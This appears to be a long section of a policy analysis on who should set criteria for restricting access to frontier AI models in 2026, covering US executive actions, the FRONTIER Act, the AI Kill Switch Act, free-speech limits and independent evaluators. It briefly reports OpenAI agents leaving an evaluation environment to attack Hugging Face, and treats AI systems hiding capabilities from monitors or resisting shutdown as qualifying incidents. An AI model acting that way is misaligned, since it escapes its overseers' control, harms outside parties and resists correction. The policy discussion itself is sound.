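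Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that the country could not regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind the results. CBS News reported on the delay on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

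### Was the system voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" that is voluntary "in name only". It argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI could hardly treat a request from officials as optional. The Center also fears that officials could secretly favour one political party by giving its organisation early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other party's.

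It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it objects to one person holding that power without rules from Congress or any outside check. Some people in the industry also wanted the government involved but disliked how it acted. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

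The administration's best reply is that the order doesn't require companies to submit models, and that the companies had their own reasons to cooperate. They got early warnings of weaknesses and could show customers that experts had checked their products. OpenAI was also uncertain about its model's risks. The administration can also argue that a 13-day limit is worth accepting if it prevents even one serious attack on a hospital or power grid.

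For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the word "licensing" was accurate for 18 days, because the directive required a licence before any foreign national could use them. Whether it fits GPT-5.6 is harder to judge. Complying delayed that model's general release by 13 days, while the directive kept Fable 5 offline for about 19. Even a modest chance that refusing would bring a similar directive could have made OpenAI comply, because withdrawing a product that customers already rely on does much more damage than launching one late. If only the number of days mattered, that chance would have had to be above about two-thirds to justify complying.

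The best way to judge whether a request is voluntary is to see what happens to a company that refuses, but no developer has publicly refused to limit a release. The nearest case came in December, when the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and neither announced a pause. This is some evidence that companies can still decline part of a request, though this one concerned research rather than a product, and it is not yet known whether the two companies will face consequences.

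### Fast decisions with little explanation

In June, the government showed that it could act against a hosted model within hours. That speed would be extremely valuable if criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals. But officials took 18 days to lift the controls, which they had imposed because of a flaw that, on the public evidence, other models could reproduce. An emergency power does less damage when officials have to justify using it soon afterward, for example by showing within three days that the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

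The government has people who could make that judgement. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and CAISI has tested many models, but their expertise helps only if officials consult them before acting. The order also covers only a narrow part of the danger. Its preview comes before a planned release to partners, so it would probably have missed the internal prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

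Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the experts were consulted or ignored. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its results until they had carried out the order. The report is weakly sourced, and any halt was incomplete, since CAISI later published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with British testers. If American models get only classified reviews, outside researchers will find it easier to check the government's assessments of Chinese models than of American ones.

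Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. This was much quicker than its court case over the Pentagon's designation, which was still unresolved in November. But Anthropic had valuable things to offer, including staff and computing power, and a small developer might have had nothing comparable. The June order also states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. Customers had even less recourse. If a clinic had moved its records system to Fable 5 that week, it could have complained only to Anthropic, which had no power to turn the model back on.

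## Should regulators set the criteria by law?

When the US government restricted AI models in June 2026, no statute specified which models it could restrict, on what evidence or for how long. Congress could write those criteria into law. Supporters argue that a public rule would bind every developer and make officials explain their decisions. Opponents expect such a law to be out of date before it takes effect, or to give politicians a power they will misuse.

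### What a law could add

A developer that restricts a model on its own may lose customers to a less careful rival. Anthropic cites this kind of pressure as a reason for not committing to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. A law removes much of the pressure within one country, because rivals there have to obey it too.

In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days, less than a quarter of his proposed minimum. Anthropic calls this a first small step, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate. So even a company that favours delay does much less of it voluntarily than Amodei would require by law.

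Legislators can also weigh harms to people who never deal with the developer, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack using the developer's model. A government may have secret intelligence that the developer lacks. If a spy agency learned that a hostile state had recruited someone at a vetted bank, officials could have the bank's access suspended.

Finally, voters can remove a government, and courts can overrule it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. But elections and courts are a weak check on decisions that officials keep secret, and officials kept much of the 2026 framework secret. A statute would make the government more accountable than a company only if it required disclosure.

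### Slow rules, few experts and foreign models

Even a law that Congress passed tomorrow would take time to work. The main federal bill gives officials 180 days to write its most important rules. If METR's recent trend continued, time horizons would roughly triple in those six months. Congress could set the procedure in law and let an agency update the tests, but US agencies normally have to publish a draft and consider comments before changing a rule.

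The agency would also need enough experts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so a shortage of testers could let models be released before their evaluations were finished. If the deadline were removed, the shortage could instead keep a safe model off the market.

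Political misuse is harder to fix with a bigger budget. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor, perhaps a company the president's family has invested in. A law can forbid this, but officials will usually have some discretion in applying it, and a biased decision can be mistaken for caution.

No national law can recall weights that a foreign company has published. The US could punish American businesses for using Kimi K3.1 Pro, but criminals abroad would still have their copies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Foreign open models are a weaker objection to a temporary limit on access.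 If open models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, a domestic rule can still give defenders several months to fix vulnerabilities.

### What should trigger a rule?

A law has to say whom it covers before it can say what they must do. The usual trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, a rough estimate is

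$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That puts it over the European Union's line of $10^{25}$ but far below California's line of $10^{26}$. With 16 trillion tokens it would take $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ and fall below both, though it might be almost as capable.

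Training compute is a useful criterion because developers can estimate it before training starts. But in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that it is becoming a worse guide to danger. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill built around a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved by using more computing power on each answer, and o1-mini, a small version that beat many frontier models at coding even though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

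Counting compute is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. If a covered model invents a way to train its successor with less compute, should the successor be covered too? Each state could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them under the threshold.

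They propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. A company might come under the law once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. The law would cover five to ten American firms, the number they estimate were at the frontier in 2025, and wouldn't need revising every time training methods changed. It would also cover companies' internal activities, including how they protect research secrets and guard against sabotage by staff. OpenAI's July incident supports covering internal activities, because the most capable model involved was an internal prototype that rules about products would not clearly have covered.

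Some laws apply to particular uses, such as hiring or medical care. Ball and Ramakrishnan use Texas's 2025 bill HB 1709 as an example to warn that such laws can burden every business that adopts AI. These laws are also hard to use for restricting access, because criminals don't declare what they plan to do.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large models, before anyone has tested them | Capable models trained cheaply, and gains from more computing per answer |
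| Tested capability | Models that show a specific dangerous skill | Skills nobody tests for, and models that hide their ability |
| Size of developer | Everything a large company does, including internal work | Small developers, and people who modify or steal a model |
| Particular use | Declared uses in areas such as medicine or hiring | Criminal uses, and danger that appears before anyone uses the model |

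Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly address whom regulators should supervise, and leave the requirements open. A large company makes harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so regulators can't use its size to decide whether a model needs vetted access. A sensible law could use size to decide who must test and report, then use capability and marginal risk to decide which models to restrict. It would also need a way to cover a small developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

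### What European and state law already requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

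Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or, as RUSI notes, have independent experts do so. The developer has to give them access. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

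The Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements, which can be unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report incidents depends heavily on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A regulator can't use its powers promptly if developers don't know when they have to alert it.

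California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places the most duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. When they release a new model, they must also disclose any general restrictions on its use, but they choose those restrictions themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

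None of these laws sets criteria for who may use a model. The Commission could ask Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.2 in Europe, but the AI Act doesn't specify whether a hospital, a bank or a security researcher should keep access.

US law sets criteria for who may work with the most dangerous pathogens. Anyone who wants to work with anthrax bacteria needs a federal security check, and the law excludes certain people, including those with serious criminal convictions. Congress could require something similar for the most restricted tiers of model access. But a list of dangerous models would need constant revision, unlike the list of dangerous pathogens, which changes slowly.

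### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft when he argued that the law should require technical testing. In the November plan, he goes further and names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

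David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones can't, especially businesses that customise many small models. He is right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but a third at one that earns $60 million.

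Lawmakers can address much of this by exempting small companies from the expensive duties, but that could leave some risks unaddressed. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long pointed to the risks of smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Exemptions also wouldn't stop large companies from influencing how a regulator defines an adequate test. A company that has already built its own testing system has an interest in seeing it become the legal standard.

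Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override the states only on the specific matters it already covers. A single national standard is cheaper to follow, but one weak law or one unwilling administration could then leave the whole country without protection.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses both compute and size as criteria. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and has two higher tiers for developers.

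| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

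These tiers answer most of Sacks's objection, because a company needs high spending as well as revenue to reach the costly ones. But officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would need only $10^{25}$ in a little over three years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without being covered by the law.

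The bill's emergency power comes closest to a law on access. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The secretary could restrict all use of the model or only use by "particular persons or categories of persons", and could also restrict a developer's internal use. But the bill has no criteria for choosing those people, so a secretary who found such a risk could again bar all foreign nationals, even if the risk had nothing to do with nationality.

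The procedure would still be much better than June's. A provisional order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and it would lapse within 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would then have 30 more days to decide and would bear the burden of justifying the order. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings based on current facts. The two periods add up to about four and a half months, by which time a comparable open-weight hacking model might well exist.

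But no court could review a provisional order until the final order came, except on certain constitutional claims. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before Anthropic could challenge them in court on any other grounds. The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as keeping an important technology away from rival countries.

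The bill's definition of danger also leaves unclear whether help with weapons counts if other AI models can provide it. The bill counts only help that is "not publicly available", but the only information it specifically excludes is what people could get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. In the Amazon case, all eight models that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic could argue that the help was already public, while the secretary could reply that help from rival models doesn't count as public. Congress would need to settle this, because it determines whether officials have to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what other AI models already pose.

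The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this clause.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still there in early September (LegiScan, 2026). That month Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable in 2026. By 2 December Congress had passed no new law on frontier AI.

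### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a narrower law the same month. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to be able to cut off a user, suspend an account or shut a system down. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A supporter of the bill, quoted by Lieu's office, says no existing law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes human control.

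The homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response after an incident. Qualifying incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, as well as a system hiding a capability from its monitors or resisting shutdown. A good score on a hacking test would not qualify, so officials could not have used this power to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

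It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents in "structured testing" and OpenAI's agents began the attack during an evaluation. Officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment. OpenAI could also point out that it had never sold the prototype, and the bill mainly covers systems companies offer to others.

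A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but asking would not suspend it. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* stresses that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The bill tells officials to consider moving essential services to a backup or an earlier model, which could have helped a clinic that relied on Fable 5 in June. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill had not become law by early December.

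### Does approval before release restrain speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. A law that requires developers to get approval before releasing a model might be a prior restraint if the model, or its output, counts as speech.

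The nearest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a program called Snuffle, but the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence. A district court agreed with Bernstein that source code, which people can read, is a form of speech. Mark and Scher (2025) say in *Governing AI R&D* that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and doesn't bind other courts.

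Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This seems reasonable, since weights are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn the author's views. The text that people produce with a model is more likely to be protected. Even if that text is protected, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system with suitable procedures. They consider limits on API access as well as on publishing weights.

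The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor may hold something back only briefly before a court reviews the decision, the review must be prompt, and the censor must justify the restriction. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of justification on the government, but judges could strike down its delay before ordinary court review if they treated the release of a model as speech.

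A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher say the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That standard would matter if the NSA turned its request about cryptography research into an order not to publish. VandeHei and Allen report that one attack found by unreleased Claude models would need an impractical amount of computing power, so the government would struggle to show that the attack is an immediate threat.

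Mark and Scher also think an approval system needs a new act of Congress, because courts expect clear authorisation before an agency takes control of such an important matter. The act should state when a developer gains a right to release its model. If that right begins with approval, officials might need to hold a hearing before withdrawing approval, but could refuse an application less formally.

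### Safeguards and what they cost

The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, if the law requires disclosure and gives developers access to the courts. The Center would also consider letting Congress override a restriction. Each safeguard would slow the use of this power or make it less secret.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed or secrecy |
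|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and written reasons | Rules that officials invent after the event | Time to prepare, and clues for attackers |
| Notice and a chance to fix the problem | Shutting down a model over a flaw that the developer could quickly repair | Attackers can keep using the model in the meantime |
| Automatic expiry | A temporary limit that becomes permanent | Officials must gather new evidence, or a needed limit may lapse |
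| Prompt court review | Political or poorly supported orders | Officials spend time on the case, and a judge has to see secret evidence |
| Reports to Congress | Restrictions that no elected opponent knows about | More people know the secret details |

Officials could avoid most of the delay by suspending a model at once and giving a judge written reasons within three days. The suspension would end after two weeks unless the judge extended it. The judge could read the details of a security flaw in private while the public saw a summary. Two weeks may be too short to test a complicated model fully, but it should be long enough to show that the danger is plausible and that other public models don't already create it.

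Congress would find it hard to override a president's decision to restrict a model. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has generally been unable to cancel an executive decision without passing a law. The president could veto that law, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to restore a model that the president wanted to keep offline. A more effective check would be for every restriction to end after a few months unless Congress voted to continue it, although a deadlocked Congress could then let a necessary restriction lapse.

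Neither bill gives customers a hearing of their own. A foreign hospital that lost access under a FRONTIER Act order would depend on the developer to challenge it, and the developer might settle with officials on terms that still denied the hospital access. The law could let affected customers submit evidence after the order took effect and require officials to answer it when deciding whether to renew the restriction. This would take staff time but wouldn't delay an emergency order, and customers could take part without seeing classified evidence.

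## Should independent third parties set the criteria?

A statute can require restrictions on dangerous models, but somebody still has to choose the test, run it and decide whether a particular applicant, such as a hospital, qualifies for access. An independent body could do this without a product to sell or an election to win. Proposals for such a body often fail to distinguish four jobs that require different skills.

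| Job | What it takes | A body that might suit it | Where that body would struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Broad expertise, and agreement among people with different interests | An international standards organisation | Answering an urgent application |
| Test the model | Skilled attackers, secure computers and deep access | A national AI institute | Processing thousands of applications |
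| Admit the customers | Identity checks, speed and knowledge of each industry | An organisation that already screens companies | Judging how dangerous a model is |
| Hear appeals | Distance from the first decision, and sight of confidential files | A small panel with a legally trained chair | Keeping technical tests up to date |

Combining some of these jobs creates a conflict of interest. A body that has rejected a water company's application can't credibly hear the company's appeal. Mingyan Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists makes a similar objection to the NSA's double role in the US system, because no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

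There is less reason to separate testing from writing the standard. Testers are usually the first to notice that a benchmark has become too easy. If they had to persuade another committee to update the threshold each time, it could be months out of date.

### Public institutes and an international standards body

Toh and Jain, in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways to assign models to access tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Legal thresholds set by regulators carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies. National AI safety institutes would assign tiers within their own countries, and an international body would publish the criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access.

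A developer would declare what its model is for and submit evidence of its safety, and the institute would audit both. The institute could place the model one tier higher until the developer showed that its safeguards worked. That is sensible for a frontier model, but a university group that couldn't afford the tests might never get its model out of the higher tier. The same bodies would also administer the conditions of access, so they would do three of the four jobs. The proposal includes no separate appeals process.

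Toh and Jain model the international body on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers exchange data. Companies mostly follow those rules because a device that ignores them can't communicate with other devices. But a developer that ignored an access standard would probably gain customers, so governments or courts would have to enforce it.

A national institute is independent of the companies it tests but not of its own government, which can cut its budget, replace its director or stop it publishing. It can also depend on foreign governments. In September, the White House tried to delay the British institute's early access to American models. A British law could protect the director's job and require the institute to publish, but Parliament can't guarantee it access to American models.

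### Private certifiers with a public licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license private organisations. Each organisation would write its own safety standards, certify developers who chose to join, and audit them once a year. Ball wants several of these organisations to compete, so that they try different methods and keep costs down.

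Developers would join for protection from lawsuits. Victims could not sue a certified developer over harm caused by customers misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Customer misuse is the main harm that vetted access is meant to prevent, so the certifier's rules would largely replace the threat of lawsuits as a reason to vet carefully. In the hypothetical liability example, $500 million of expected damages outweighed a $200 million gain from general release. Once certified, the company would no longer expect to pay most of that $500 million, and only the certifier's rules would discourage it from general release.

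Ball also considers weaker protection, which might stop at $500 million of property damage or only presume that a certified developer took reasonable care. This would keep developers worried about the largest disasters, though fewer might join the scheme. Neither version covers harm from a developer's own use of a model, so victims of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could still sue.

The commission would include officials such as the director of the government's standards institute, along with members chosen by Congress and the president. It could investigate certifiers and revoke their licences, but would not have broad authority to make rules. If it revoked a licence, every developer using that certifier would lose its protection, including the careful ones. Ball hopes this would stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

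Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $30 million a year and the protection is worth $500 million. The developer should then avoid that certifier only if the yearly chance of revocation is above 6%. The actual chance might be lower, especially for a popular certifier, because a commission would hesitate to strip protection from half the industry over one company's failure.

### A neutral gatekeeper

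Neither design would give a rejected customer a decision from someone outside the original process. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* came closer. When OpenAI was still deciding which applications could use GPT-3, the paper suggested that one option was to delegate those decisions to a trusted and neutral third party.

This idea is less developed than the others, but it addresses a conflict of interest that exists in 2026. A security firm that competes with Anthropic's code-scanning service has to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. A neutral gatekeeper would have no commercial stake in the decision. It could also check a firm's identity once for several developers.

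If one gatekeeper screened applicants for every developer, a wrongly rejected firm would have no other developer to try, and a central list of everyone with access to dangerous models would attract thieves. Like a regulator, the gatekeeper would lose no sales by refusing people, so it may turn away too many honest applicants. Anyone judging its performance would need to count those applicants as well as the criminals it admitted.

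### What American states have enacted

California's SB 813 was originally similar to Ball's proposal. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* describes a version in which the attorney general would have designated private regulators for renewable three-year terms. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification could have protected developers in court. In a later version, described by the California State Assembly, a state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for private auditors to apply. Legislators removed the commission in August.

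Under California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A court can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The auditors have no role in deciding which customers get access to a model or in hearing appeals. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

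From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials. But a compliance audit can only show whether a company followed the rules, not whether the rules are good.

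Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of verification organisations and that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot. Fathom campaigns for such organisations, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by a licensed body. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan. These schemes are too new to show whether such organisations can do the job.

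The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813 partly because it doesn't require auditors to have a minimum level of experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. Many of the group's members could face such audits, so it has an interest in the outcome, although one member, OpenAI, supported the bill. The objection is still a good one, because a state's approval could make an inexperienced auditor look more reliable than it is. But the field is so young that requiring a long record would leave very few candidates.

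### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

The most obvious weakness of private evaluation is that a developer can choose an evaluator likely to approve its model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An AI evaluator that depends on a few developers for its income would face similar pressure to approve their models.

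Developers could benefit from shopping around even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose each evaluator has an independent chance $r$ of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If a developer can try $k$ evaluators and publish only the best result, its chance of getting at least one approval is

$$1-(1-r)^k$$

With $r=0.2$ and five evaluators, that chance is about 67%, compared with 20% for a single evaluator. The public would see one favourable report and never learn about the others.

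California's law lets verification organisations charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but forbids making payment depend on the result. A developer can still hire a more lenient organisation the next year, and evaluators know that. Ball suggests making evaluators sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from it. Those rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but would also exclude some of the people who best understand the models.

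Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models for the US government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They also have secure facilities and technical staff. But they would not be independent of the Defense Department, which would designate them and is both a customer for these models and a party to a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

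Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign an evaluator by lottery. Developers would also have to register every evaluation before it began, so they couldn't hide the unfavourable ones. But there are only a handful of competent evaluators, so a lottery can't offer much variety, and the same few people may keep moving between evaluators and developers.

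| Design | Independence | Funding | Expertise and secret evidence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institute | From companies, not from its government | Taxpayers | Strong in testing; staff can get security clearance | Depends on national law |
| International standards body | From any one state or company, if membership is broad | Members or governments | Broad expertise, but little chance of seeing classified results | None until a state or contract adopts its standards |
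| Ball's licensed certifiers | At risk if a few clients dominate | Probably the developers they certify | Can recruit from industry; would need clearance for classified tests | Certification limits lawsuits |
| Liu's research centres | From developers, not from the agencies that sponsor them | Government | Existing technical staff and secure facilities | Federal agencies make the final decision |
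| California's verification organisations | Required by law, but clients can choose whom to hire | Developers may pay market rates | No fixed minimum experience in the statute | Audits are voluntary but relevant in court |

Security clearance is a particular problem for appeals. A panel can't review a rejection properly if it can't see the intelligence behind it. Even if the panel has clearance, a foreign hospital usually won't, so the hospital might have to answer an accusation it isn't allowed to see.

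### How a private standard became law

A private body can also do damage without taking money from anyone it regulates. Ball describes how the American Law Institute, a private organisation that tries to make state laws more consistent, helped to change who pays when a product injures someone. Victims had found it very hard to prove that a manufacturer was negligent, but in 1964 the institute endorsed strict liability, which can make a manufacturer pay even if it was careful. Most states adopted the rule within a few years.

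By the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, along with day-care providers and local governments, were struggling to afford or even find insurance. The federal government created a separate compensation scheme to keep vaccine makers in business. States spent the following decades limiting damages and changing the rules of evidence. The institute replaced its 1964 text in 1997.

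Supporters of the original rule argue that it made companies invest in safety, and Ball, who is arguing against relying on lawsuits to govern AI development, has reason to emphasise its drawbacks. Still, the episode shows how a standard from respected experts can spread across a country much faster than anyone can correct its side effects, even when no one has bribed the institute or sought out a lenient expert.

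Ball uses this history to criticise the courts, but it is also a warning about his own plan to let private bodies write standards. His best reply is that, with several competing bodies, one body's mistake would affect only its own clients. That protection would weaken if judges began to treat one body's standard as the normal level of care. California's law could encourage this, since courts can consider an audit that follows an "identified" standard. The Business Software Alliance complains that the law doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how.

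An access standard could fail in the same way. If experts set the threshold for restriction too low and every developer adopted it to protect itself in court, small hospitals might be unable to get useful models from any developer. A fixed date for reviewing the standard would help, if the reviewers heard from the people it excluded.

### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also want an existing international network of AI testers to make testing methods easier to compare. This would be a modest step towards the standards body that Toh and Jain propose.

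The promise on outside testing is much vaguer. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A developer could therefore refuse an evaluator and still claim to have kept its promise. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires nothing new where authorities have neither set nor recognised any. The declaration has no criteria for who should get access to a restricted model.

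*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The list of supporters has changed since the meeting. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

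In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies found it easier to sign a text that let them decide when testing was appropriate.

### Dividing the work

No single body seems suited to all four jobs, so dividing them may work better. A legislature could decide what restrictions are for, a technical body could set the threshold, developers could continue to screen their own customers, and a separate panel could hear appeals. For example, Congress might forbid the general release of any model that lets many more people disable a hospital's computers than existing tools do. The technical body would choose a test and a pass mark, and update them every few months. A clinic rejected by a developer could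 appeal to the panel, which would see the full file and could overturn the decision.

The version of SB 813 with a state commission would have divided up the first two jobs and had private auditors check the results. Liu's plan leaves the threshold for models with the NSA, adds outside assessors and has a different agency publish the criteria for trusted partners. This plan is better suited to classified evidence, but federal agencies would still make the final decisions. Ball's competing certifiers could adapt faster than either system, but different developers would follow different rules. Customers might find those differences confusing, or might welcome the chance to apply to another developer after being refused.

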